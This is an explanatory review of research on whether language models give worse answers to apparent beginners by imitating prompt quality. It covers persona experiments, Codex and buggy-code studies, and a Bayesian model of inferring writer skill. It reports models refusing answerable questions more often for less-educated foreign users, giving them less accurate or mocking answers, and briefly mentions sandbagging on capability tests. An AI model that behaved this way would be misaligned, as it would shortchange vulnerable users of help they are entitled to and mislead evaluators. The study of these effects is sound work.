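# Do language models answer beginners worse because they imitate the quality of the prompt?

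## Worse answers to apparent beginners, and two explanations

Some large language models answer the same question correctly less often when the prompt suggests that the person asking has little schooling, little experience or weak English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, measured this effect with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They gave a model each question on its own, then gave it the same question and answer options after a short first-person biography of an invented user. Anthropic's Claude Opus chose the right answer 95.6% of the time with no biography, 91.7% after the biography of an American with little formal education, and 69.3% after a similar biography of an Iranian.

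Any biography adds material unrelated to the question, which might itself distract a model. A fairer comparison is between two biographies that differ only in schooling, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote such pairs, with identical hobbies and very similar wording. Claude scored 94.1% after the educated American's biography and 94.8% after the educated Iranian's. After the less educated versions, its score was 2.4 percentage points lower for the American and 25.5 points lower for the Iranian. Of the other two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 showed no significant drop after any of these biographies, while Meta's Llama 3 lost accuracy on the science questions after all of them, including the educated ones.

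These models are old by the field's standards, but the problem persists in newer ones. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, collected responses from 34 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to rewritten versions of real users' prompts for writing tasks. Overall response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts.

### Wrong answers and simple answers

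A simpler answer, with easier words or less detail, can suit a beginner and still be correct. A teacher can tell a ten-year-old that the Earth takes a year to go round the Sun and give an astronomer the figure to several decimal places, and both answers are true. Only less correct answers, which assert something false or pick the wrong option, need explaining here.

A reply can mock the user and still be entirely correct. One of the invented users was Alexei, a man from a small Russian village who introduces himself in broken English. Asked what to call a diagram that shows values by the height of rectangles, Claude replied, "A bar graph, Alexei. Bar graph is right answer." A user might well resent having their English mocked like this.

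The distinction matters for reading the research, because many experiments measure only how complicated an answer is. A common measure, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, depends on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word, so "The Earth goes round the Sun" and "The Sun goes round the Earth" get the same grade, although the second is false. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested whether more recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have the skill of adjusting jargon, length and the amount of information to the audience. The amount of information is harder to judge than the other two, because an answer can omit so much that it misleads. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of that difficulty because the right option is the same for everybody.

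Refusals also lowered the accuracy figures. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported correct answers as a share of all questions, so a refusal counted the same as a wrong answer. Across their experiments, Claude declined 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when the prompt contained no biography. Some of the drop in Claude's accuracy therefore comes from declining questions it could have answered correctly, and an explanation of its wrong answers may not explain its refusals.

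Researchers have sometimes called this behaviour "sandbagging". According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Ethan Perez and colleagues used the word in 2022 for a model that endorses misconceptions or generates false information when the user appears less educated. Perez and colleagues compared users described as "very educated" and "very uneducated" on a single set of questions about common misconceptions, and did not report how the models scored with no description at all. The word now also has a second meaning that does not concern the treatment of beginners. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for instance, uses it for a model deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities.

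### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a high one for "Paris". The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The context is all the text available to the model at that moment. It includes the user's question, anything the user has said about themselves, earlier exchanges, and any part of the answer the model has already written. The model receives Alexei's biography as part of this text, along with the question about the diagram.

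The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train these models in stages. Pre-training on an enormous quantity of text produces a base model, which has learned only to predict what comes next. A base model given an exam question may well continue with a second question, because exam papers list one question after another. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses selected examples, human judgements of the model's answers, and problems in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the result. After post-training, the model normally answers the exam question.

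Linear probes are one of two research methods that recur in the evidence on what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from these numbers, essentially by taking a weighted sum and checking whether it passes a threshold. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Maia-2, a model that predicts the moves of human chess players. The probes covered 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, and were right about 96% of the time on positions not used in training.

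A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because a probe can pick up anything that correlates with the property of interest, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, a probe for "this user is a beginner" might be detecting short sentences.

Steering is a way to check. The experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is running and looks at how the output changes. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, took the average activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The difference is a direction, *e*, which they treated as the model's representation of the user's expertise. They then replaced the activations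 *h* at one layer with

*h* + α*e*

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. Positive values raised the reading level of the answers to work-related questions, and negative values lowered it. That is good evidence that something like an estimate of the user's expertise can influence how a model writes. Fuentes and Mueller did not measure whether the answers to those questions were correct, however, so the experiment concerns simple answers and leaves wrong ones open.

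Steering does not always work either. *Operational Proto-Introspection* went on to try seven ways of choosing a direction that might make a model's answers correct more often. None produced a consistent improvement, though the tests were small. Researchers may therefore be able to read a signal without being able to steer with it.

### Imitation of the prompt, or an estimate of the user

The first explanation is imitation. A model that has learned to continue text will continue it at about the quality of what came before, even when it could do better. The best-known example of this quality matching is OpenAI's early programming model Codex, which wrote buggier code after buggy code. On this view, poor answers to beginners are the same behaviour in conversation. One of Claude's replies to a user with little schooling looks very much like this, because Claude writes as such a person might instead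 of answering the user: "I reckon I ain't never heard of no amniotic eggs".

The rival explanation is that the model forms an internal estimate of how much the user knows, and this estimate determines how good the answer is. Another of Claude's refusals fits this explanation better. It told a user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", which addresses the user directly in the assistant's own voice.

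A low estimate of the user more obviously explains why an answer is simple than why it is false. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the false answers. The training data may reflect the prejudice of native speakers, who tend to judge non-native speakers less intelligent and less competent. And during post-training, human raters who know little about a topic probably reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give such people false answers that match their beliefs. The biography experiments tested neither conjecture.

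Single replies cannot show which explanation is right, and neither can a biography like Alexei's, which combines bad English with a statement that the writer had little schooling. The two explanations make different predictions only when a knowledgeable person writes badly or a person who knows little writes well.

| Prompt | Prediction if the answer follows the quality of the text | Prediction if the answer follows the user-competence estimate |
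|---|---|---|
| Careful prose, user says he or she is an expert | Accurate | Accurate |
| Prose full of mistakes, user says he or she is an expert | Less accurate | Accurate |
| Careful prose, user says he or she is a beginner | Accurate | Less accurate |
| Prose full of mistakes, user says he or she is a beginner | Less accurate | Less accurate |

Stated this way, either explanation could be proved false. Imitation of the text's quality would not explain the gap if mistakes in the prompt had no effect on accuracy once the user's apparent knowledge was held constant. The other explanation would fail if no internal signal tracked the user's knowledge separately from the prose, or if steering that signal changed the vocabulary of the answers but not their accuracy. Each explanation could also account for some of the errors.

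Imitation might also be selective. Zhou and colleagues found that models mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality but did not copy its misspellings into their answers. For the models they tested, this rules out a crude version of the imitation explanation, in which every flaw in the prompt reappears in the answer. Prompts for writing tasks are poorly suited to testing whether models also imitate a prompt's factual accuracy.

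Accuracy can also fall for two reasons that don't depend on either explanation. First, a badly written prompt may say less clearly what the user wants, so even a willing expert would answer it worse. This information loss cannot account for the biography results, because the question never changed. Second, the input may be so unlike the training data that the model performs worse, which is a robustness failure. *Who's Asking?* (2025) offers some support for this. Across six models and five sets of questions, descriptions of the user that were unrelated to the topic typically lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 55% of its original level on a set of biomedical questions. Descriptions that matched the topic could raise it. An irrelevant description need not suggest a beginner, and Llama 3's losses after the educated biographies may also be a robustness failure.

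### Why the two explanations may overlap

The table treats imitation as a response to the prose alone, which may be too narrow. Suppose a text begins with a confident mistake about photosynthesis. Someone who gets one thing wrong is more likely to get the next thing wrong, so a model will predict the next sentence better if it treats the mistake as evidence about the writer. Estimating writer quality, meaning the skill or care of the unseen writer, therefore helps a model imitate text. In a chat, the writer of the prompt is also the user. After post-training, the model could use the kind of estimate it learned to make in pre-training to judge what the user knows, and the second explanation would then be a result of the first.

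This broader form of imitation changes one row of the table. When someone writes in a flawless sentence that he left school at twelve, that is still evidence about what he would write next, so a model that imitates writers might become less accurate after it too. The two accounts still differ because an imitating model writes the answer that a person like the user would give, while in the rival account the model writes an assistant's answer, adjusted to that person.

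The chess model Maia-2 takes a player's rating as an input and is trained to reproduce the moves of players at that rating, including their blunders. Jiao and colleagues selected positions in which the model blundered when set to a low rating but found the best move when set to a high one. Their probes recovered chess concepts almost equally well at every rating, so the weaker play did not come from a loss of the knowledge they measured. They then retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into a choice of move, using the better moves as targets. On new positions, accuracy at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model therefore still had most of the relevant knowledge when it imitated a weak player, but used it differently.

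Maia-2 is given the player's rating, though, while a language model would have to infer a user's ability from the text. Maia-2 also doesn't answer users. Its task is to play the move a weak player would play, which a chatbot should avoid doing when a weak player asks for advice.

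## Code models that are given buggy code

The idea that a language model matches the quality of its prompt comes mainly from an experiment on computer code. Code suits such an experiment because researchers can run a program and check the results, whereas readers may disagree about whether an essay is good.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of models that OpenAI made by training its GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python code. The code came from GitHub, a website where programmers publish their work, and plenty of it was poor. Codex counts as a base model because OpenAI still trained it to predict the next token. One variant, which OpenAI trained to write descriptions of functions, sometimes wrote "I just found this function online", which is useless as a description but is the kind of thing people write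 above code they have copied.

### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that they wrote. Each exercise gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. A solution counts as correct if it passes the exercise's automatic tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the exercises with one attempt at each. Researchers call this measure pass@1.

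To test the effect of buggy code in the prompt, they took 30 of the exercises and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. A subtle bug is a mistake in code that runs, often without an error message, but gives wrong results. In one exercise, the function should sort the letters within each word of a sentence. The buggy solution uses `s`, the whole sentence, where it should use `i`, the current word. It works for "hello", which is a single word, but fails for "Hello World!!!". Another function should list the planets between two that the user names, but the buggy version works only when the user names the planet nearer the Sun first. For Earth and Mercury, it returns nothing when it should return Venus.

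They then gave Codex models of various sizes 158 exercises to solve. Each exercise came after three solved exercises with correct solutions, three with subtly buggy solutions, or none. Some prompts also included the instruction "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" just before the new exercise. The new exercise was never among the three examples, so Codex could not copy the answer from them.

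The temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, was 0.2. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.2, if one token has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, the software chooses the first about 88% of the time. A temperature this low prevents many random errors, so the bugs in Codex's answers are less likely to be due to chance.

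Codex solved fewer of the new exercises after buggy examples than after correct ones. The instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not eliminate the gap, and the gap was wider for larger models. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex did significantly worse than it was capable of.

The design rules out some uninteresting explanations. The correct and buggy examples came from the same 30 exercises, so the two kinds of prompt were similar in length and subject. The examples were also finished functions that the new one did not need to use, so Codex could have written a correct solution while ignoring them.

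McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, point out that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller ones did. The larger models did, however, fall further below their own performance after correct examples. Some of this difference arises because they had more correct answers to lose. In the main HumanEval test, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the exercises, while the largest model solved almost 29%. If buggy examples spoiled the same fraction of every model's correct answers, the drop in percentage points would still grow with size.

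The lower score with no examples is also ambiguous. Codex may write at roughly the average standard of GitHub unless the prompt suggests something better. But three correct solutions also show the model how to lay out an answer and how hard the exercises are, which could raise its score even if the quality it imitates stays the same.

Chen and colleagues also asked Codex models to write code that sets up encryption. The prompts were standard and contained no errors, but the models frequently chose clearly insecure settings, such as keys that were too short. Those settings must have come from the training data, because they weren't in the prompts. Another security check concerned malicious software packages whose names are misspellings of popular ones. When the prompt began with the misspelled start of such a name, Codex completed it, although a careful programmer would have noticed the mistake.

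Chen and colleagues warned that code that looks right but isn't could particularly affect novice programmers who rely on it too much. If Codex also writes more bugs after buggy code, beginners are more at risk because they make more mistakes and are less able to spot the ones Codex adds. However, the experiment did not involve beginners or any other users. The prompts contained only code, descriptions of exercises and occasional instructions.

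### Whether Codex was misaligned

Chen and colleagues presented the result as a case of misalignment, the term for an AI system that does not do what its user or developer intends. A system that fails because it lacks the ability is only incompetent, so they needed a test to tell the two apart. Under their test, a model is misaligned if it produces output B when the user would prefer output A, and it is capable of two things:

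- producing A instead;
- distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

They used "capable" broadly. A model is capable of a task if some technique, such as a better prompt or a small amount of further training, can bring out the ability without adding it, or if the model can do something else that requires that task.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* bases its conclusion that Codex was misaligned on one observation and one assumption. The observation is that Codex wrote better code after correct examples, which the paper takes as evidence that it could also have done so after buggy ones. The assumption is that a little further training would enable Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code. This is plausible, and the instruction did have some effect, but no such training was done.

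The test doesn't depend on whether Codex has intentions, and Chen and colleagues thought it unclear whether a model like this has any. But they found it more natural to describe Codex as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful. They therefore predicted that confused code would lead to more confused code, insecure code to more insecure code and biased code to more biased code, regardless of whether the model could do better. They also expected Codex to add such flaws at some rate even after fairly good code.

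Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarised the paper in his *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the experiment for showing a model that "knows" how to do what people want but is not "motivated" to do it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to this description, and saw GPT-3 and Codex as simulators of whatever processes produce text. On this view, a model that continues buggy code with more buggy code is working as intended, because it was trained to find the most probable continuation.

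The commenter also thought the result too obvious to count as misalignment. In most well-known cases of AI misbehaviour, the commenter argued, the system exploits a loophole that its designers overlooked. Here, anyone who understood that Codex outputs the most probable next token would expect the bugs, and would write them too if asked to play Codex's part. Shah replied that he cared whether the model solved his problem, regardless of what it was trained to do. He argued that a foreseeable outcome can still be misaligned, as with a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips. He added that he meant Codex had no motivation to help, not that it was motivated to do something else.

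By the end of this exchange the commenter saw no real disagreement between them, and both accepted roughly the same account of why Codex wrote the bugs. The choice of word matters little for whether models imitate the quality of their prompts. The commenter also suggested that a model with no motivation of its own might be easy to control, because one could redirect it just by changing the prompt. This was only partly true of Codex, since correct examples improved its code but simply asking for correct code improved it only a little.

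### Unfamiliar prompts and misleading examples

The evidence that Codex could have written better code comes from prompts with correct examples. It may have been unable to do so after buggy examples, in which case its worse code would be a robustness failure caused by the unfamiliar prompts. Chen and colleagues raised this objection and called it probably the most important subtlety in interpreting their result.

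They considered a robustness failure unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs that are common there, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. This argument is convincing for each bug on its own but less convincing for the whole prompt, since three exercises in a row, each with a careful description followed by a wrong solution, may be rare on GitHub even if every bug in them is common. It would have been useful to test prompts that were just as unusual but free of bugs. If correct solutions in an eccentric programming style had lowered the scores equally, imitation would have looked much less likely.

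A gap that widens with model size also doesn't settle whether the cause is imitation. It would point to imitation if larger models coped better with odd input, but they can be more sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that the scores of larger models varied more with the format of the prompt, even when its content stayed the same.

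Alternatively, Codex may have taken the three buggy examples as a definition of the task. People often give a base model a task by showing it solved examples. After "cat: chat, dog: chien, horse:", a good base model will write "cheval" without being told to translate into French. Three exercises with wrong solutions could likewise set the task of writing wrong solutions. Codex would then have done the task set by the examples without needing to infer anything about the programmer's skill.

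McKenzie and colleagues studied how examples can mislead a model in this way. They held a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger, and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. In one winning task, the prompt describes a series of bets and asks whether each was the right decision. The example answers are all correct, but the people in the examples who take good bets always win and those who take bad bets always lose. In the last question, David accepts a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, and he wins. The answer should still be no, because it was a bad bet. Smaller models answered roughly at random, while many larger ones consistently got such questions wrong because they had picked up the rule that whoever wins made the right decision.

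The examples in Codex's prompts were wrong and not just misleading, so McKenzie and colleagues classified the Codex result separately from the bets, as "unwanted imitation", along with models' tendency to repeat common misconceptions and social prejudices. They reasoned that bugs tend to follow bugs in the training data, so a model predicts better by expecting them, even though the user wants the best code it can write. This argument supports the imitation explanation but adds no new evidence, because they were interpreting the published result and did not repeat the experiment.

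Which of the two readings is right affects what to expect from stronger models. McKenzie and colleagues thought that a model misled by its examples would eventually become capable enough to work out the real task from the instructions. GPT-4, for example, did well on the bets. They found it harder to predict what would happen with unwanted imitation. A stronger model might learn when to disregard such patterns, or it might become better at detecting signs of a careless programmer and matching them. Codex's weak response to the instruction does not show which reading is right, because a base model has not been trained to follow instructions.

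How far the result applies to beginners depends on why Codex wrote more bugs. If it needed a list of wrong answers to extend, the effect is unlikely to harm a student who asks for help with one faulty program. If the bugs served as evidence about the person who wrote them, a single faulty program might be enough to cause the effect.

### Finishing a program that contains a bug

Programmers often want a code model to finish a function that already contains a mistake. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023). They took correct solutions to HumanEval exercises and changed one operator in each to its opposite, such as a plus sign to a minus sign. They then cut each program off somewhere after the change and asked a model to write the rest. In one exercise, the function should report whether a bank balance ever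 falls below zero. The altered code subtracts each deposit instead of adding it.

They named the resulting set of 1,896 unfinished programs buggy-HumanEval and used it to test two families of code models, CodeGen and InCoder. The table gives their pass@1 scores. In the last column, the models received only the function's description and first line.

| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with one wrong operator | Description and first line only |
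|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion parameters | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| InCoder, 1 billion parameters | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| InCoder, 6 billion parameters | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

A single wrong character in the partial code reduced the models' success rate to almost zero. They did worse than when they were given no partial code.

The way Dinh and colleagues built the set suggests that this result has another explanation, though at first it looks like quality matching on a large scale. They kept an altered program only if it failed some test when joined to its original, correct ending. A model that wrote that same ending would therefore fail. To pass the bank account exercise, it would need to account for the balance going the wrong way and write something unusual to compensate.

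The bug usually did not change what the models wrote. Dinh and colleagues inspected the larger CodeGen model's output by hand and found this failure in 90% of instances, where its usual completions were the same after the buggy code as after the correct code. If the model had been matching the quality of the buggy code, its own lines should have become worse, but they were still lines that would have suited the correct program.

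Their attempts at repair support the same conclusion. They passed the finished programs through RealiT, a separate system that corrects common mistakes such as wrong operators. Afterwards, the larger CodeGen model scored 23.6% on the programs that had begun with a wrong operator and 27.7% on those that had begun correctly. The smaller model scored 22.5% and 22.2%. RealiT evidently damaged a lot of good code, since the larger model had scored 54.9% on the correct beginnings without it. But when both sets of programs went through the same repair, the original bug made little or no difference, as one would expect if the models had written equally good endings in both cases.

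A model that continues common patterns in spite of its prompt is doing almost the reverse of imitating it. For example, one winning task in McKenzie and colleagues' contest asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Small models typically copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it against instructions. McKenzie and colleagues also describe related work in which Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped the meanings of two built-in Python functions, and larger models handled the change less well. McKenzie and colleagues attribute both results to a strong prior, where what a model learned in training outweighs what the prompt contains. The same explanation fits most of the failures on buggy-HumanEval.

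In the other common kind of failure, the model's output did change after the bug, but the finished program was still wrong. Quality matching could explain some of these cases, but difficulty is an equally good explanation, because the model could only add lines at the end, not correct the operator. Programmers seldom write code that compensates for an earlier mistake and leaves the mistake in place, so the models would have had few examples to learn from. In one case, though, where the altered code tested whether two things were equal instead of whether they were different, the model rearranged the remaining steps and produced a correct program.

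The models' probabilities also contained some information about where the bugs were, but ordinary completion made little use of it. Dinh and colleagues searched each line for tokens that a language model rated much less probable than its own first choice, and had the most suspicious line rewritten before the code model completed the program. This raised the larger CodeGen model's score from 3.1% to 24.9%.

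Artificial bugs may not be representative, so Dinh and colleagues built a second set from programming contests. They found people who had submitted a program that failed and then one that passed, and gave the models the first half of each to continue. The models scored between 24.1% and 37.8% on the successful programs and between 1.2% and 4.3% on the failed ones. The two beginnings came from the same person and differed by no more than about 20 characters, so the failed one contained little evidence of a worse programmer. RealiT helped much less on this set. With the larger CodeGen model, the repaired programs scored 4.7% after a buggy beginning and 19.4% after a correct one. The scores do not show whether the lines the model added were worse this time or RealiT could not fix these more varied mistakes.

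### Repeating the mistakes in the training data

Models can also produce a bug that is nowhere in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 bugs that programmers had made and later fixed in open-source Java projects. For each bug, they gave the models the code before the faulty line and asked them to continue it. They then compared the first line of each answer with both the buggy line and the corrected one. As a control, they had the models complete 546 ordinary lines of the same types, taken from the same files where possible.

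The table shows how often the answer was identical to the line in question. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, was added to the seven models in the main study.

| Model | Ordinary line | Corrected version of a once-buggy line | The old bug itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.52% | 27.66% | 27.84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.42% | 22.89% | 16.67% |
| GPT-4 | 29.85% | 12.27% | 10.81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.85% | 13.92% | 11.90% |

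GPT-4 was less than half as likely to produce the right line where a programmer had once written a bug as it was for ordinary lines. Prompt quality is a poor explanation for this gap. Guo and colleagues removed the faulty line before the model saw the code, and most bugs in the collection involved only one line, so there was usually no known bug left to imitate. The ordinary lines mostly came from the same files and would have reflected much the same standard of programming.

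Difficulty is a simpler explanation for the gap. Guo and colleagues chose the lines because a programmer had got them wrong, so they were probably harder than average. The models' results also varied with the type of line. They produced about twice as many buggy lines as correct ones when calling a method, which requires the right name and inputs, but 2.62 correct lines for every buggy one when declaring a variable.

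Difficulty alone does not explain why the models so often made the same mistake as the original programmer. Guo and colleagues report that, of the models' lines that resembled the bug more than the correction, 44.44% were identical to the historical bug. But the rates they list for the seven models average 36.7%, and pooling all of these lines gives 39.8%. GPT-4o's rate was 82.61%. These percentages are much higher than those in the table because they count only the lines that resembled the bug more than the correction.

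Guo and colleagues attribute the identical lines to memorisation. The projects are public and researchers widely use this collection of bugs, so both the faulty and the corrected versions may well have been in the training data. A model that has memorised a file might then reproduce either version. GPT-4o exactly reproduced 151 of the corrected lines and 152 of the buggy ones.

A second test helps to check this explanation by using bugs from between October 2021 and September 2023, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. GPT-4o copied the historical bug exactly in 117 of its 567 buggy lines, or about 21%, compared with 83% on the older collection. Gemma-7B, a smaller model from Google, copied 15% of the older bugs and 19% of the newer ones. The fall for GPT-4o suggests that most of its exact copies of the older bugs came from memory. However, the two collections contain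 different code, so the age of the bugs may not be the only reason for the fall.

However, an identical bug need not come from memory. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the code needed the outline of a shape named `p2`, but the programmer had typed `p1`. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have memorized the file, but anyone might confuse such similar names, and a model trained on people's code would learn to make their common mistakes. That is still a kind of imitation, but of the training data in general, and it would happen no matter how good the prompt was.

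Random error is a less likely cause. Guo and colleagues generated several answers and chose the one most similar to the rest, which should remove occasional errors. Among the lines that resembled either the buggy or the corrected version, the proportion closer to the corrected one stayed at about half, so the models must have repeatedly produced the same wrong lines. They also followed the buggy versions more noticeably when given more of the preceding code. Extra context makes a particular file easier to recall, but it also gives more evidence of how well its author writes code, so this finding is compatible with both memorisation and quality matching.

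Guo and colleagues' scoring method limits what these figures can prove. They compared the text of each line with the bug and the correction but did not run the code, so a line that worked could count as a failure if it was worded differently from the correction or resembled the bug. Since a bug and its correction often differ by only a few characters, a model that got most of the line right and guessed the rest would come closer to each about equally often. The average model's results were split this way, with 151 lines closer to the correction and 149 closer to the bug. Ten volunteers, students and professional developers, checked 300 of the classifications and agreed with 83.7% of them, but with only 73.8% of those that placed a line near the correction.

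DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the most recent model in any of these experiments. Its results resembled those of the older models, which suggests that training in reasoning did not by itself remove the difficulty with lines that had once contained bugs. Coding models have improved much since then, so the percentages are probably out of date. Guo and colleagues removed the buggy line before the model began, so DeepSeek-R1's results also provide little evidence about whether reasoning protects a model from imitating bugs in its prompt.

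## How predicting the next token leads to matching quality

Good and bad programmers both publish code, usually without labels to distinguish them. A model that can tell them apart predicts the next token better, and a short calculation shows that this is enough to produce quality matching.

Let *x* be the text so far, *y* a possible continuation and *q* the quality of the unseen writer. If the training text comes from writers of differing quality, the best possible prediction is

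P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *q*) P(*q* | *x*)

where the sum runs over every level of quality. P(*y* | *x*, *q*) is the probability that a writer of quality *q* would continue *x* with *y*. P(*q* | *x*) is the probability that the writer has that quality, judging by *x*. The prediction is therefore an average over possible writers, weighted by how likely each one is. Signs of carelessness in *x* give careless writers more weight, which raises the chance of errors in *y*.

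*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) uses a formula of this form to explain how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. In place of quality, the paper's formula has a "concept", meaning whatever the sentences of a document have in common, such as the order in which short biographies give a name, a nationality and an occupation. The sentences of a document can also share their writer's carelessness.

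### A worked example

Suppose careful writers put a bug in 5% of their functions, careless writers put one in 40%, and each group writes half the code. If nothing in the context indicates which group is writing, the model's predicted bug rate is the average of the two, 22.5%.

Suppose the context contains one buggy function. A careless writer is eight times as likely as a careful one to write one, so the probability that the writer is careless rises from 1/2 to 8/9. The predicted bug rate for the next function is 8/9 of the careless writer's 40% plus 1/9 of the careful writer's 5%, or 36.1%.

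Clean code has the opposite effect. A careful writer produces three clean functions in a row with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, and a careless writer with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. After seeing three clean functions, the model should put the probability that the writer is careless at 21.6 / (21.6 + 85.7), or 20.1%.

| Functions already in the context | Probability that the writer is careless | Predicted bug rate in the next function |
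|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 22.5% |
| Three clean | 20.1% | 12.0% |
| One buggy | 88.9% | 36.1% |
| Three buggy | 99.8% | 39.9% |

With no context, the bug rate is more than four times the careful writer's 5%. A model that can write as well as the careful group will therefore write extra bugs even before the user makes a mistake. This is one possible explanation for Codex's weak results when it had no examples.

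A buggy function also affects the prediction more than a clean one. It takes five clean functions to outweigh one buggy one, because bugs are fairly rare even among careless writers, so a clean function is weak evidence of a careful writer. After ten clean functions and no buggy ones, the predicted bug rate is about 5.3%, still slightly above the careful writer's.

These results depend heavily on how much the writers differ. If careless writers put bugs in only 10% of their functions, a single buggy function in the prompt would raise the predicted rate from 7.5% to 8.3%, a change few experiments would detect. One wrong character in good code may also be weak evidence about its author, which would fit Dinh and colleagues' finding that such a bug usually left the models' endings unchanged.

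### Whether bugs cluster by writer

The calculation assumes that quality persists within a document. If every function had the same chance of a bug regardless of who wrote it, earlier bugs would not help the model predict later ones, and the prediction would stay at 22.5%.

Xie and colleagues tested a comparable condition with small models and artificial text. Each training document followed one of five concepts, which determined which tokens were likely to follow which. Models trained on this text could infer the concept from examples in a prompt and complete a new example correctly. Models could not do this if they were trained on documents that all followed a single concept, or on text whose tokens followed one another at random. The models trained on five concepts also failed on prompts from concepts outside their training text. By analogy, a model trained on code of only one standard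 would have no other standard to match.

Real programmers do seem to differ persistently in how often they introduce bugs. Falcão, Barbosa and colleagues (2018), in *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs*, studied eight open-source projects with 6,537 bug reports in total. The larger the share of a developer's past contributions that had introduced bugs, the more likely the next one was to introduce a bug too. Contributions were also more likely to introduce bugs when they came from developers who habitually ignored norms such as including tests and keeping changes small. A model could detect some of these habits without detecting any bugs.

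Inexperience is a less reliable sign of buggy code. Falcão and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which experienced developers introduced fewer bugs and two in which they introduced more. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) found that, in most of the projects examined, the percentage of buggy contributions fell as developers contributed more, with a correlation of −0.8 in two projects. The findings may disagree because experienced developers take on harder work. Whatever the reason, beginners and experienced developers differ less consistently in how buggy their code is than the careless and careful groups in the example.

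Bugs also cluster by file, though this is weaker evidence about writers, partly because longer files have more room for bugs. *From Verification to Herding* (2026) cites studies of large industrial programs in which 20% of the files contained 80% of the defects. But *The Distribution of Program Sizes and Its Implications* (2009) found that a few of the largest programs in Eclipse, a programming tool, accounted for a large proportion of its defects. Bugs also don't usually come in groups. In the projects in *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025), more than 80% of the modules had no known faults, and most of the faulty ones had just one. At the level of whole projects, Falcão and colleagues found that contributions to older ones were less likely to introduce bugs.

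The case for persistence is thus reasonably good for individual programmers, which is what the mechanism depends on, but it may not carry over to questions in ordinary language. A misspelled question would lower the accuracy of the answer in this way only if false statements were more common in training text with more misspellings. That is plausible, but studies of bugs cannot establish it.

### Whether models make and follow this prediction

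A model must also have learned that earlier errors predict later ones. Xie and colleagues' proofs assume that a model fits its training distribution exactly, and no real model does. In one version of their experiment, accuracy rose from 60.2% for a 4-layer model to 84.7% for a 16-layer one. If larger models are also better at inferring a writer's quality, this could help explain why buggy examples reduced the performance of the larger Codex models more.

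If a predictor followed the formula exactly, its current forecast would equal the average of the forecasts it might make after seeing the next function, weighted by their probabilities. In the worked example, the next function has a 22.5% chance of being buggy, which would raise the forecast for the function after it to 36.1%, and a 77.5% chance of being clean, which would lower that forecast to 18.5%. The weighted average is 22.5%, the same as the forecast made before seeing either function. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate it, in which case their learning from prompts is not strictly Bayesian. However, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers, the networks behind most current language models, mimicked the Bayesian predictor.

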